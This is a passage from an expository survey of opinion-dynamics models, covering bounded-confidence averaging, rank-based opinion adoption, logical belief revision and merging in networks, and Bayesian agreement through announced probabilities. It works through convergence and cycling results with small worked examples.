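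A group can also look settled long before it is. Let Ana, Ben and Carl start at 0, ½ and 1, with the same links, and add Dana, whose only link is to Ana, at 1.4999. Ben stays at ½, and Ana's distance from him halves every round. After 13 rounds, Ana is less than 0.0001 from Ben and comes within range of Dana. In the next round she jumps to about 0.83. Starting Dana closer to 1.5 can make this delay as long as we like. Parasnis and colleagues proved that, because of such delays, some networks have no upper limit on the time needed to get close to the final profile. They also found networks that do have a limit, for example those where agents fall into groups and each agent has links to everybody outside its own group.

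Bhattacharyya and Shiragur avoided this problem by counting only the rounds in which the group is not nearly stable, however they are spread over time. There are at most order n⁵(ε/δ)² of them. For single updates in random order, Berenbrink and colleagues proved that a network with m links becomes nearly stable after an expected number of updates of at most order

nm²(ε/δ)².

Since m is less than n²/2, this is also at most order n⁵(ε/δ)². The proof uses the energy function

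Φ(x) = Σ min{(xᵢ − xⱼ)², ε²},

summed over all links. Suppose agent i hears k others and moves a distance s when it updates. Averaging brings it closer to them overall, and the sum of the squared distances between i and these k agents falls by exactly (k + 2)s². The move may take i out of range of one of them, but Φ then counts that link as only ε², which is less than the squared distance. It may also bring i into range of someone new, which lowers Φ further. So Φ falls by at least (k + 2)s².

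The remaining step is to show that some agents have a substantial distance to move. If two agents who influence each other differ by more than δ, a point between their opinions splits the agents into a lower and an upper set. Pulls between agents in the lower set cancel when added up, so the total pull on that set comes from the upper set and is more than δ. The upper set is pulled downwards by the same amount. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a random update therefore lowers Φ by at least 3δ²/(2nm) on average. Since Φ is at most mε² at the start and is never negative, the expected number of updates before the group is nearly stable is at most ⅔nm²(ε/δ)².

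Φ also cannot rise under synchronous updating, because all agents include their own opinion in the average. Under majority rule, by contrast, the number of links between disagreeing agents can rise when everyone updates at once.

Berenbrink and colleagues also simulated single updates with ε/δ = 100. The number of updates grew like n³ when the agents formed a chain, and apparently like n⁴ when a chain joined two fully connected groups. Both match the order of growth in the proof for these starting profiles. Koglin and colleagues cite a proof that the worst case needs on the order of n⁴ updates when ε/δ is constant.

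### Unequal confidence bounds

If Ana's confidence bound is larger than Ben's, she may listen to him while he ignores her, and the energy argument fails. In 2012 Anahita Mirtabatabaei and Francesco Bullo conjectured that opinions still converge under synchronous updating, and simulations seemed to support the conjecture. In October 2026, Etesami and Touri disproved it in *Heterogeneous Hegselmann-Krause Dynamics Need Not Converge* with an example of six agents whose opinions repeat every ten rounds.

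The six agents form pairs that mirror each other around ½ and have the same bound, so it is enough to follow the lower three. One stays at 0 because its bound is only 0.001. A cautious agent with a bound of 0.25 starts at about 0.139, and an open-minded agent with a bound of 0.59 starts at 0.4.

1. The cautious agent hears only the agent at 0, so its opinion halves in every round. Its mirror image moves towards 1 in the same way.
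2. The open-minded agent stays at 0.4 as long as it can hear this mirror image. When the mirror image moves out of range, the open-minded agent drops to about 0.25.
3. The cautious agent now hears the open-minded one and follows it back up. Its mirror image comes back down.
4. Once the mirror image is within range again, the open-minded agent returns to 0.4. The cautious agent is back at 0.139, and the cycle restarts.

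Etesami and Touri also proved that opinions on a single scale cannot form a cycle of period two here, which is the only kind of cycle that majority voting with symmetric influence allows.

With opinions on three issues, a cycle can persist whatever the timing. In *Cycles of Arbitrary Period in Multidimensional Heterogeneous Hegselmann–Krause Dynamics*, Proskurnikov and Zabarianska (2026) add up two agents' differences on each issue to get the distance between them. Four agents with a bound of 2 hold (0, 0, 0), (9, 0, 0), (0, 9, 0) and (0, 0, 9), and Eva, with a bound of 10.5, starts at (1, 1, 1). She is at distance 3 from the first agent and 10 from the other three, so she averages all five opinions, including her own, and moves to (2, 2, 2). The other three are now at distance 11, so she averages her opinion with only the first agent's and moves back to (1, 1, 1). The other four agents never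 move, so Eva alternates between these two positions under every fair schedule. With three or more issues and suitable measures of distance, five agents can produce cycles of any period. Groups of four or fewer never cycle under synchronous updating.

Agents can also differ in how far their influence reaches rather than how far they listen. *Non-convergence in heterogeneous Hegselmann-Krause dynamics* (Hegarty, Ognissanti and Wedin, 2026) gives an example of 53 such agents whose opinions approach a cycle of 55 rounds. Small changes to the starting opinions and ranges of influence do not make the group converge.

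*Convergence of the Heterogeneous Deffuant-Weisbuch Model* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2024) proves that under the Deffuant rule, random pairwise meetings make every opinion converge with probability one, even if agents have different positive bounds and step sizes. From any set of opinions, some sequence of meetings gathers the agents into tight clusters too far apart to influence one another, and random meetings eventually produce such a sequence. In the limit, any two agents either agree or differ by at least the larger of their bounds. *Convergence Properties of the Heterogeneous Deffuant-Weisbuch Model* (2019), by the same researchers, shows that convergence is exponentially fast on average if agents move at least halfway towards each other. With smaller steps, some groups can take arbitrarily long.

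The condition that bounds are positive matters because agents who never change their opinions can keep others moving forever, as in the gossip models. Similar fluctuations appear in the 2018 tutorial when extremists have very narrow bounds. The theorem of Chen and colleagues implies that these fluctuations must die out if the bounds are positive. This is because other agents will sometimes meet an extremist often enough in a row to come within its range, and the extremist then starts to move too.

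The opinions may even converge to a profile that is not stable. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl start at 0, ¾ and 1¼ with bounds of ½, ½ and 1, and anyone who hears the other person in a meeting moves a third of the way towards them. Ben approaches 1 from below and Carl approaches it from above. Carl never hears Ana because he is always more than 1 away from her, but he would hear her if his opinion were exactly 1.

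### Adopting an opinion by its rank

Agents who adopt an opinion that somebody already holds can reach exact agreement even one at a time. In the model of Koglin and colleagues from November 2026, everyone can see everyone and has the same confidence bound. An updating agent ranks the m opinions within its range, including its own, from highest to lowest, and adopts the one in position f(m). If f(m) = 1, it always adopts the highest, and if f(m) is about m/2, it adopts the median. Koglin and colleagues proved that the group always settles, under both kinds of timing, if the position rises by at most one with each extra opinion in range and never falls:

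0 ≤ f(m + 1) − f(m) ≤ 1.

Under synchronous updating, this condition keeps agents from overtaking one another. Suppose Ben's opinion is higher than Ana's. Dropping some of the lowest opinions from Ana's range and adding some higher ones gives Ben's range. Dropping the lowest opinion cannot lower the choice, since f does not rise when m falls. Adding an opinion at the top moves every other opinion down one place, but f increases by at most one, so the choice again cannot fall. Ben's new opinion is therefore at least as high as Ana's new one.

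Agents who agree also stay together, because they see the same opinions. If the number of different opinions stays the same after a round, each group of agreeing agents must have kept its place in the order. No new opinions can appear, so nobody has moved. Any round in which someone moves therefore removes at least one opinion, and all n agents settle within n − 1 rounds. Agents at 1, 2, …, n who always adopt the highest opinion within a distance of 1 need exactly n − 1 rounds.

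If f jumps by two, synchronous updating can cycle. Let ε = 1 and start Ana at 0, Ben at 1 and Carl at 2. Counting their own opinion, agents who see two opinions adopt the higher, and agents who see three adopt the lowest. Ana sees two and adopts 1, Ben sees three and adopts 0, and Carl sees two and keeps 2. Ana and Ben have now swapped opinions, and they swap again at every later step. When agents update one at a time, everyone ends up at 1 if Ana goes first. If Ben goes first, he and Ana end up at 0 and Carl stays at 2.

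For agents that update one at a time, Koglin and colleagues proved upper bounds on the number of updates that actually change an opinion. These bounds hold even if an opponent picks the order, and ℓ is the number of different opinions at the start.

| Opinion that agents adopt | Position f(m) | Changes before settling, at most of order |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 1 | nℓ |
| k-th highest, or the lowest if there are fewer than k | min{k, m} | nℓ² |
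| Median | about m/2 | n²ℓ |
| Any rule that meets the condition | rises by 0 or 1 | n²ℓ² |

The proof for the median uses the sum of min{|xᵢ − xⱼ|, ε} over all pairs of agents. The median minimises the total distance to the opinions in range, so each change lowers the sum by at least the distance the agent moves. That distance could be tiny, but the rule depends only on the order of the opinions and on which ones are within range of each other. One can respace the opinions so that different ones are at least ε/ℓ apart without changing either. Each change then lowers the sum by at least ε/ℓ. The sum starts at no more than εn(n − 1)/2, so there can be at most ℓn(n − 1)/2 changes.

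If agents adopt the k-th highest opinion they hear, their opinions must eventually stop changing. For each boundary between two neighbouring opinions, let the count be the number of agents above the boundary whom an agent just below it can hear. If the count is at least k, agents can cross the boundary only upwards, which raises the count. If it is less than k, they can cross only downwards, which lowers it. Each crossing therefore moves the count farther from k. A weighted sum of these distances over all boundaries rises with every change of opinion, and it has an upper limit, so the changes cannot continue forever.

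In simulations where the next agent to change was chosen at random, adopting the median took far fewer changes than its upper bound. The number of changes per agent stayed roughly constant in groups of up to 32,000. When agents adopted the highest opinion instead, the total number of changes grew roughly with n² if the starting opinions were dense enough.

When the condition does not hold, opinions can cycle even if agents update one at a time. Suppose ε = 1, Ana and Ben start at 0, Carl and Dana at 1, and Eva at 2. Agents adopt the lowest opinion they see if they see all five, and the highest otherwise. Anyone at 0 cannot see Eva and so moves to 1, while anyone at 1 sees everybody and moves to 0. Eva stays at 2. If they update in the order Ana, Carl, Ben, Dana, Eva, the two pairs swap opinions in the first pass and swap back in the second.

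This group eventually settles if its agents update in random order, but a larger group built the same way can take extremely long. With 41 agents, 20 start at 0, 20 at 1 and one at 2, and each step updates one agent, chosen at random from those whose opinion would change. The larger of the camps at 0 and 1 is more likely to lose a member, so their sizes keep returning towards 20 each. The changes go on until one camp is empty, which takes about 550 billion updates on average. If all the agents at 0 moved first, 21 updates would be enough.

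## Beliefs expressed as logical formulas

Some beliefs, such as "if the restaurant is open, it will be full", are more complicated than a number or a favourite restaurant. Logicians write them as formulas, which can leave questions open and can contradict one another. An agent who hears something new may therefore have to choose which older belief to give up. If all agents respond to all their neighbours at once, their beliefs can cycle, unless the agents never give up any belief. If they respond to one random message at a time, any group whose members all influence one another reaches consensus with probability one, but an agent with two contradictory sources never stops changing its beliefs.

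### Revising one belief and merging several

Suppose the friends care about two questions, whether a restaurant is open and whether it is cheap. The four possible combinations of answers are called possible worlds, and a belief is the set of worlds it allows. "It is open" allows two of the four. A stronger belief allows fewer worlds, and an agent with no opinion allows all of them. With k yes-or-no questions there are 2ᵏ worlds, which gives 15 consistent beliefs for two questions and 255 for three. Because the number of beliefs is finite, synchronous updating with deterministic rules must settle or cycle, as shown earlier.

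Belief revision means accepting new information while giving up as little of the old belief as possible. If the two are compatible, the agent believes both. Otherwise, it picks the worlds closest to its old belief among those the new information allows. Suppose Ana believes that a restaurant is open and cheap, and then learns that it is closed. If distance is the number of questions on which two worlds differ (the Hamming distance), she now believes that it is closed and cheap. Under the drastic distance, which is 1 between any two different worlds, she believes only that it is closed.

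Belief merging combines several beliefs without favouring any of them. One common method adds up each world's distances from all the beliefs and keeps the worlds with the lowest total. Suppose Ana believes a restaurant is "open and cheap", while Ben and Carl believe it is "closed and expensive". With the Hamming distance, Ana's world has a total of 4, the two mixed worlds have 3 and Ben and Carl's has 2, so the merged belief is the majority's. If only Ana and Ben merge their beliefs, all four worlds have a total of 2, so merging leaves them with no opinion. They lose even their shared belief that the restaurant is open exactly if it is cheap. The drastic distance would preserve this belief, because it gives the lowest total to their original two worlds.

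### Six ways to respond to neighbours

*Belief Revision Games* (Schwind, Inoue and colleagues, 2015) uses these operations to model networks in which all agents update at the same time. It compares six policies, which differ in how much weight agents give to their own beliefs. The table gives each policy a short name and applies it to Ana, who believes p, and Ben, who believes not-p, when they listen only to each other.

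| Policy | The agent's new belief | Ana and Ben together | Taking turns, Ana first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt | The neighbours' merged view | They swap forever | Both end with not-p |
| Defer | The neighbours' merged view, plus what fits of its own belief | They swap forever | Both end with not-p |
| Pool | A merger of its own belief with each neighbour's, all counting equally | Both lose their opinion | Both end with not-p |
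| Halve | A merger of its own belief with the neighbours' merged view | Both lose their opinion | Both end with not-p |
| Refine | Those of its own worlds closest to the neighbours' merged view | Both keep their belief | Both keep their belief |
| Refine separately | Those of its own worlds closest to the neighbours' separate beliefs | Both keep their belief | Both keep their belief |

Under adopting and deferring, the pair behaves like the copying pair from the first section. Under pooling and halving, p and not-p cancel out, so after a synchronous step neither has an opinion. If Ana goes first, only she loses her opinion. Ben then hears nothing that contradicts his belief, so he keeps it, and Ana adopts it on her next turn. Synchronous updating is therefore better here at preventing an arbitrary winner, but it leaves both without an opinion.

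The two refining policies can also give different results. Suppose Ana believes p, and her three neighbours believe "p and q", "not-p" and "neither p nor q". With the drastic distance, the neighbours' merged view is "neither p nor q". Ana's two worlds are equally far from it, so refining leaves her belief unchanged. If she refines using each neighbour's belief separately, she also comes to believe q, because one neighbour allows the world where p and q are both true and none allows her other world.

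The order of updates also matters in groups that reach consensus. In an example adapted from Schwind and colleagues, three students guess the topics of an exam. Ana believes that bubble sort will come up and binary search won't. Ben believes that binary search will come up, and that if bubble sort comes up, quick sort will too. Carl believes only that binary search won't come up. Ben emails both others, who don't know each other, and everyone combines beliefs using the Hamming distance. Under synchronous updating, all three agree after two rounds that bubble sort and quick sort will come up and binary search won't.

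If Ben updates last, the three reach the opposite conclusion about binary search. Ana and Carl both drop their opinion because Ben disagrees with them. By Ben's turn, nobody contradicts him, so he keeps his belief and the others adopt it, although two of the three began by believing the opposite.

### Which policies always settle

Beliefs always settle under the refining policies, because agents can rule out worlds but never readmit them. Every agent keeps at least one world, so n agents facing k questions can change their beliefs at most n(2ᵏ − 1) times in total, under any schedule. However, agents who contradict each other at the start will always contradict each other.

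The schedule can still affect where refining ends. Suppose Ana believes that p, q and r are all true, Ben believes that p is true and that q and r are either both true or both false, and Carl believes that p and r are false. Ben listens to Ana, and Carl listens to Ben. If Carl updates before Ben or at the same time, the closest of Ben's worlds to Carl's is "p true, q and r false", so Carl decides that q is false. If Ben updates first, he comes to believe that all three are true, and Carl then decides that q is true. Carl cannot reverse either decision later.

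In *Conciliation and Consensus in Iterated Belief Merging* (2005), Gauwin, Konieczny and Marquis had already studied a version in which everyone responds to the merged view of the whole group, including their own belief. They proved that agents who put their own beliefs first always settle, but end up sharing a possible world only if they shared one at the start. They conjectured that agents who put the group's view first also settle, and proved it for some ways of merging. They tested every group of up to three agents and three questions, and all settled in fewer than five rounds. Including one's own belief in the merged view prevents the swap between Ana and Ben. Merging their beliefs gives no opinion, which contradicts neither of them, so both keep their beliefs.

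The other four policies in the table can cycle. Schwind and colleagues showed this with a one-way ring in which Ben listens to Ana, Carl to Ben and Ana to Carl. Ana starts with p, Ben with not-p and Carl with no opinion. Under adopting, the three beliefs travel round the ring with period three, and deferring soon leads to a similar cycle. Under pooling and halving, the period is six. With + for p, − for not-p and 0 for no opinion, the profiles are

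(+, −, 0) → (+, 0, −) → (0, +, −) → (−, +, 0) → (−, 0, +) → (0, −, +) → (+, −, 0).

These agents take account of their own beliefs. That prevents cycles when agents average numbers, but it doesn't here, because an agent who believes p and hears not-p loses its opinion completely and then adopts whatever it hears next. If the three take turns updating in the order Ana, Ben, Carl, they all believe p after two passes.

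### Responsiveness against stability

The refining policies always settle because agents never again allow a world they have ruled out, which Schwind and colleagues regard as a defect. They call a policy responsive if an agent must allow at least one world it had ruled out whenever its belief contradicts that of every neighbour and the neighbours' beliefs are compatible with one another. The refining policies are not responsive, while adopting, deferring and halving are responsive but can cycle.

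Pooling is responsive with the drastic distance but not always with the Hamming distance. Suppose Carl believes that p, q and r are all false. Ana believes that p is true and that q and r have the same truth value, while Ben believes that q is true and that p and r have the same truth value. The only world Ana and Ben both allow is the one in which all three are true. That world is three steps from Carl's, so its total Hamming distance from the three agents' beliefs is 3. Carl's own world has a total of 2, because Ana and Ben each allow a world one step from it. Carl therefore keeps his beliefs and ignores theirs.

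Responsiveness and stability are logically compatible. An agent could drop all its beliefs when its neighbours jointly contradict it and otherwise never change. This policy is responsive, and it is stable because each agent changes its beliefs at most once. But agents who follow it never take on new beliefs, and the conflict arises for policies that let them do so.

### Networks without directed loops

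Schwind and colleagues proved that if influence never runs in a loop, all six policies converge under the usual ways of merging beliefs. As with majority voting, it is enough to show that an agent's beliefs settle once the beliefs it hears have stopped changing.

Under adopting, such an agent takes on the fixed merged view at its next update. Under deferring, its belief then implies that view, so later updates don't change it. For pooling by summed distances, let m be the lowest total distance at one of the agent's updates. Any world the agent adopts has distance zero from its new belief, so that world's total at the next update is at most m. The total is below m if the agent had previously ruled the world out. The lowest total therefore never rises. Once it stops falling, the agent can only remove worlds from its belief, and this must also stop. The same proof works for halving.

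This argument covers a case missing from the proof in *Belief Revision Games*. That proof assumes that once an agent's neighbours settle, the agent only removes worlds, but an agent who believes p and hears not-p first loses its opinion and so adds a world. The result is still correct, and it also holds for every fair schedule because this argument requires only that the agent keeps updating on everything it hears.

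### One random message at a time

In *BeliefFlow* (2024), Schwind, Inoue and colleagues changed the model so that each step involves a single message. One agent sends its current belief to another, who revises in response, and no other agent's belief changes. The sender and receiver are chosen at random, with probabilities that may depend on earlier messages, but every permitted pair always has at least some fixed positive probability of being next.

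Each agent ranks all possible worlds by plausibility and believes that the true world is among the most plausible ones. The rest of the ranking determines what the agent would believe if it had to give up its current belief. For instance, Carl may believe that there will be no lockdown tomorrow, but that if there is one, the trains will stop.

An improvement operator is an update rule that makes the worlds that fit a message more plausible relative to those that don't, without changing the order within either group. One message may not convince the receiver, but in BeliefFlow some fixed number of repetitions always does. Suppose Ana considers "open and cheap" most plausible, then "open and expensive", and hears that the restaurant isn't cheap. Under one-improvement, which moves the fitting worlds up by one level, the two worlds become equally plausible. She now believes only that the restaurant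 is open, and a second message convinces her that it is expensive. Under restrained revision, which moves the most plausible fitting worlds to the top, one message is enough.

Schwind and colleagues illustrate the process with an example about a lockdown. Ana believes that a lockdown will happen, Ben believes that the trains will run, and Carl has the beliefs just described. Ana can write to Ben and Carl, Ben to Carl, and Carl to Ana. Ana and Carl use one-improvement, and Ben uses restrained revision.

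1. Ana writes to Ben, who now expects a lockdown with trains running.
2. Ana writes to Carl, who no longer rules out a lockdown but still rules out one with trains running.
3. Carl writes to Ana, who concludes that there will be a lockdown without trains.
4. Ana writes to Ben, who adopts this belief.
5. Ben writes to Carl, who adopts it too.

A different order can lead them to the opposite belief. If Carl writes to Ana first, she loses her opinion. If Ben then writes to Carl, Carl to Ana, and Ana to Ben, all three end up believing that there will be no lockdown and that the trains will run.

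### Why well-connected groups agree

A network is strongly connected if every agent influences every other, directly or indirectly. Schwind and colleagues proved that agents in such a network always reach consensus.

Every finite sequence of messages occurs infinitely often with probability one, because each message always has at least a fixed positive chance of coming next.

Second, some sequence of messages makes one agent, say Ana, believe everything that anyone in the group believes. The messages follow a route along the links that visits everyone and ends at Ana. Each agent on the route writes to the next repeatedly until the next is convinced. Each receiver then believes everything the sender believes, so the beliefs accumulate along the route. If the route visits someone twice, only their latest belief matters.

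Third, Ana never changes her belief again. Let W be the set of worlds she now allows. Everyone else allows at least the worlds in W, so the sender and receiver of any later message have compatible beliefs. An improvement operator then makes the receiver accept both its own belief and the sender's, which can rule out some worlds but never any in W. Ana allows only the worlds in W, so her belief stays the same.

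Finally, everyone who hears from Ana allows exactly W, then everyone who hears from them, and so on until the whole group agrees.

This guarantee depends on random messages. With one question and restrained revision, every receiver copies the sender, so agents in a one-way ring can cycle forever if messages follow a fixed rotation.

### An agent with two contradictory sources

The result for networks without loops does not hold in BeliefFlow. Suppose Carl listens to Ana, who always believes p, and to Ben, who always believes not-p. With probability one, Ana eventually writes to him enough times in a row to convince him, later Ben does the same, and this repeats forever. Schwind and colleagues proved that Carl never settles, whichever improvement operator he uses. He does settle under any of the six policies from *Belief Revision Games*, because he always considers both sources together.

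How often Carl changes his mind depends on his revision operator. If Ana and Ben are equally likely to write and p is the only question, under restrained revision he believes whoever wrote last, so he believes p half the time. Under one-improvement, each message moves him one step along the scale from p to no opinion to not-p, and he spends a third of the time in each state. His beliefs on other questions can still settle. If Ana believes "p and q" and Ben believes "not-p and q", Carl eventually believes q for good.

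Schwind and colleagues also asked which networks settle whatever the agents believe at the start. They divided the network into blocks of agents who all influence one another, at least indirectly. Beliefs always settle if each block listens to at most one other block. They state that this tree-like structure is also necessary, but some networks without it always settle too. For example, if Ben listens to Ana and Carl listens to both, Ben ends up believing everything Ana does, so the two cannot contradict each other for long and Carl always settles. Beliefs can fail to settle only when a block listens to two others and neither of those influences the other, even indirectly. Those two can then hold contradictory beliefs forever.

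The same division into blocks shows how to spread a belief through the whole network. If an outsider keeps writing to one member of each block whose members listen to nobody outside it, everyone will eventually accept the belief for good. A computer can quickly find a smallest set of people to target. Interventions are less predictable in synchronous belief revision games. Schwind and colleagues found cases where the whole group accepts a statement, but would no longer do so if one member had believed it from the start.

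Schwind and colleagues also measured how long consensus takes. They simulated 20 agents with beliefs about four yes-or-no questions, which gives 16 possible worlds. All the agents used one-improvement, and every permitted message was equally likely. The researchers ran each type of network 10,000 times. When everyone could write to everyone, half the runs reached consensus within 500 messages, or about 25 per agent. The same was true of two types of network designed to resemble real social networks, one with many local links and a few long ones, the other with a few very popular members. Sparse random networks, rings and two-way chains were far slower, sometimes taking tens of thousands of messages. When an outsider promoted a fixed belief, the time until everyone accepted it followed a similar pattern, except on one-way rings.

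### How much of the difference is due to timing

BeliefFlow differs from belief revision games in three ways. Only one agent updates at a time, it hears one neighbour instead of all of them, and it revises a ranking instead of a single formula. Schwind and colleagues contrast the cycles in belief revision games with the consensus in BeliefFlow, but simple cases show that timing explains only part of this difference.

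Two agents who listen only to each other each hear one message per update in both models. If they use restrained revision on a single question, they behave like the copying pair, where timing alone determines whether opinions cycle or settle.

The timing of updates doesn't matter for Carl and his two contradictory sources, because only Carl ever changes his beliefs. As in the gossip models, he keeps changing them only because he hears one source at a time.

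The consensus theorem also depends on each update using a single message. If the six friends in two circles of three pool their beliefs instead, the two circles never agree with each other, even when the friends update one at a time in random order. In BeliefFlow, a friend sooner or later hears from their one contact in the other circle several times in a row and changes sides, and the whole group eventually agrees.

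The simulations all used single random messages, so they cannot separate the three causes either. A direct test would run the same operator on the same networks and vary only which agents update at each step.

### Strong and weak influence

A simpler rule allows a direct comparison of schedules. Liu, Seligman and Girard (2014), in *Logical dynamics of belief change in the community*, consider friends who each believe p, believe not-p or are undecided. Friendship is mutual, and nobody counts their own opinion. In their main version, two kinds of influence can change a belief:

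- Strong influence: if all of an agent's friends believe p, the agent adopts p.
- Weak influence: if at least one friend believes p, none believes not-p and the rest are undecided, an agent who believes not-p becomes undecided.

The same applies with p and not-p exchanged. Weak influence therefore removes a belief but never creates one.

Two friends who believe p and not-p swap beliefs forever if they update simultaneously. Liu and colleagues mention sequential updating but analyse the simultaneous case. They conjectured that a connected group fails to settle only if, for every agent, all friends hold one belief and all friends of those friends hold the opposite one. If they are right, a single undecided member would be enough to stop the changes.

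The conjecture is true. Two friends in the same state never change, because friends who share a belief protect each other from contrary influence, and an undecided friend rules out strong influence. The rest of the group then settles outwards from such a pair, because the friends of a fixed agent can move only towards its state, as in the earlier result for agents who change only when everyone they listen to disagrees with them. If no two friends match, consider an undecided agent. If its friends disagree with each other, it can't change, and a friend who became undecided would match it. If they all believe p, it adopts p, and any friend who doesn't become undecided at that step matches it. If they all become undecided, the agent keeps p while they stay undecided, and they can change only by adopting p, which creates a match. So at least one agent becomes fixed whenever two friends match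 or someone is undecided. Otherwise, every pair of friends disagrees, and everyone switches at every step.

When agents update one at a time, the group settles under every fair schedule. If no two friends match, any change immediately creates a match. An agent under strong influence adopts the belief that all its friends share. An agent under weak influence becomes undecided and so matches at least one friend, because the influence would have been strong if none of its friends were undecided.

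Asynchronous updating settles more reliably than synchronous updating, but it does not necessarily lead to agreement more often. In an example from Liu and colleagues, Ana, Ben, Carl and Dana sit around a table, and each is friends with the two people next to them. Ana and Carl believe p, Ben believes not-p and Dana is undecided. Under synchronous updating, Ana and Carl become undecided while Ben and Dana adopt p. Ana and Carl then return to p, so everyone believes p after two steps. If they instead update one at a time in alphabetical order, Ana becomes undecided because of Ben, and then Ben becomes undecided because of Carl. Nobody changes after that, which leaves Carl as the only one who believes p.

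### Opinions on linked issues

Logical formulas can also describe which combinations of opinions are possible. In *Propositional Opinion Diffusion* (Grandi, Lorini and Perrussel, 2015), agents answer yes or no to each of several questions. For instance, residents may decide whether to build a swimming pool and whether to build a tennis court when there is no room for both. All agents update at the same time, and each combines the opinions of those it listens to using a rule that always gives a permitted combination.

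Grandi and colleagues proved that opinions settle if influence contains no loops, except that agents may listen to themselves. This requires that if an agent's update rule selects a combination of opinions, it still selects that combination when one more agent switches to it. Otherwise, an agent who listens only to itself might keep reversing its opinion. If nobody listens to themselves, the final opinions are also the same under every fair schedule, because the opinions of agents who listen to nobody determine all the others.

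If all agents listen to everyone, including themselves, and use the same rule, they combine the same opinions and agree after one synchronous step. They then stay in agreement as long as the rule respects unanimous opinions. Agents who update one at a time may each see a different set of opinions, so immediate consensus is not guaranteed.

Loops are less likely to keep opinions from settling if agents change only when all the others they listen to agree on a combination. Grandi and colleagues showed that opinions then settle if no two loops share an agent and every loop has at least one member who also listens to somebody outside it. Once the outsiders have settled, this member can change at most once, as in the similar result for majority voting, so opinions cannot keep circulating round the loop under any fair schedule.

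Majority voting on each question separately can produce a forbidden combination. Suppose the residents can afford at most two of a pool, a tennis court and a garden. Ana wants the pool and the court, Ben the pool and the garden, and Carl the court and the garden. Each project has a majority, but the residents can't afford all three. The problem doesn't arise if each restriction involves only two projects, such as "not both the pool and the court". Any two majorities share at least one person, so if both projects had a majority, somebody would have wanted the forbidden pair.

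When beliefs depend on one another, the order in which an agent considers them can also matter. In an example from Liu and colleagues, Dana believes q, believes that q implies p, and therefore believes p. All her friends believe q, but none believes p and some believe not-p. If she considers p first, weak influence makes her drop it, and to stay consistent she also drops q. When she then considers q, her friends persuade her to believe it again, and p follows. If she considers q first, she keeps it, but then considering p makes her drop both. If she keeps alternating between the two, she never settles, even though her friends' beliefs never change.

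To avoid this, Liu and colleagues let friends influence the ranking of possible worlds directly. An agent changes how it compares two worlds only if all its friends agree on the comparison. This removes the need to choose which belief to consider first, but it can make rankings circular. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl are all friends and rank three worlds from least to most plausible. Ana ranks them u, v, w; Ben ranks them v, w, u; and Carl ranks them w, u, v. Ben and Carl both consider u more plausible than w, so Ana adopts that comparison. She now considers v more plausible than u, w more plausible than v, and u more plausible than w. If they all update together, Ben and Carl end up with the same circular ranking. The three then agree on every comparison, but no world is the most plausible.

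## Agents who reason from what others announce

In the rules covered so far, agents respond to what others believe without asking why they believe it. Ana might instead treat Ben's opinion as evidence of what he has seen, and remember all such evidence. If announcements only lead people to rule out possibilities, opinions settle under any schedule, though private messages may leave people in disagreement. If announcements only make some possibilities seem more likely than others, beliefs can still cycle, even when every announcement is true.

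### Two people who exchange probabilities

Ana and Ben initially think it equally likely that a restaurant is open or closed. Each then gets a private signal that is right 60% of the time. Ana's signal points to "open" and Ben's to "closed", so they simultaneously announce probabilities of 60% and 40% that it is open. Each works out the other's signal, sees that the two cancel out, and moves to 50% for good. If they had instead copied each other's latest number at every step, they would have swapped numbers forever. If both signals had pointed to "open", both would have announced 60% and then moved to 69%, whereas averaging would have left them at 60%.

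Ana can interpret Ben's number because they share a common prior, meaning that they agreed on the probability of every possibility before receiving any private information. They are also Bayesians, who revise probabilities by discarding the possibilities that new information excludes and rescaling the rest. Robert Aumann showed in 1976 that the probabilities of two such people must be equal once they are common knowledge, which means that both know them, both know that both know them, and so on. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) proved that, with finitely many possibilities, the two always reach the same probability if they keep taking turns announcing their current probabilities.

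For example, someone draws one of nine cards numbered 1 to 9, and there is a prize if the card is 3 or 4. Ana learns whether the number is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Ben learns whether it is in 1–4, is in 5–8 or is 9. The card is 1, and they take turns announcing their probability of a prize.

| Speaker | Cards the speaker thinks possible | Announced probability | Cards that fit all announcements so far |
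|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1–3 | 1/3 | 1–6 |
| Ben | 1–4 | 1/2 | 1–4 |
| Ana | 1–3 | 1/3 | 1–3 |
| Ben | 1–3 | 1/3 | 1–3 |

Ana announces 1/3 twice, but Ben learns more from the second announcement. If the card had been 4, his announcement of 1/2 would have made her certain of a prize, so her unchanged answer rules out that card. If they announce simultaneously, Ana announces 1/3 and Ben 1/2 in each of the first two rounds, and both announce 1/3 in the third.

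Ana and Ben must agree once neither learns anything more from the announcements. At that point, Ana would announce the same probability p in every possibility that fits what everyone has heard, since otherwise her announcement would rule some out. Her information divides these possibilities into groups, and the probability is p within each group, so it is p overall. By the same argument, the overall probability equals Ben's announcement, so the two announcements are equal. The argument works for any number of people who hear every announcement, whether they speak at the same time or in turn.

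### Why announcements cannot cycle

An agent's information sorts the possibilities into groups whose members the agent cannot tell apart. If agents remember everything, a message can split a group but never merge two. With N possibilities, an agent's groups can split at most N − 1 times, so n agents can learn something at most n(N − 1) times. This holds under every schedule, synchronous or not, as long as everyone knows who speaks to whom at each step. An opinion can change only when its holder learns something, so opinions must eventually stop changing.

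Agents who forget earlier announcements may never agree. Suppose Ana and Ben each combine their own clue about the card with only the latest announcement, and treat that announcement as if it were the other person's first. Ben hears 1/3, concludes that the card is not 7, 8 or 9, and announces 1/2. Ana hears 1/2, concludes that the card is between 1 and 4, and announces 1/3. They repeat these numbers forever, so their beliefs settle at different values.

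A list of announcements does not show whether people are still learning. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that two Bayesians can repeat the same conflicting probabilities for any chosen number of steps and then suddenly agree. They later proved in *Rational Dialogues* (2023) that any finite list of alternating announcements could come from two Bayesians, as long as nobody contradicts an announcement of 0 or 1.

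Their method adds possibilities that explain each announcement, working backwards from the last one. Suppose Ana says that the restaurant is open with probability 90%, Ben says 10%, and Ana immediately agrees with him. These announcements would make sense if there were 90 equally likely possibilities. In 80 of them, Ben has seen that the restaurant is open. In the other ten he has seen nothing, and it is open in only one. Ana cannot tell the possibilities apart, so she says 81/90, or 90%. Ben has seen nothing, so he says 1/10. Ana can then rule out the 80 possibilities in which he has seen that it is open, and she agrees with him. Adding further layers of possibilities can produce much longer arguments.

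*The Complexity of Agreement* limits how long two people are likely to keep disagreeing. *The Complexity of Agreement* proves that after at most

1/(δε²)

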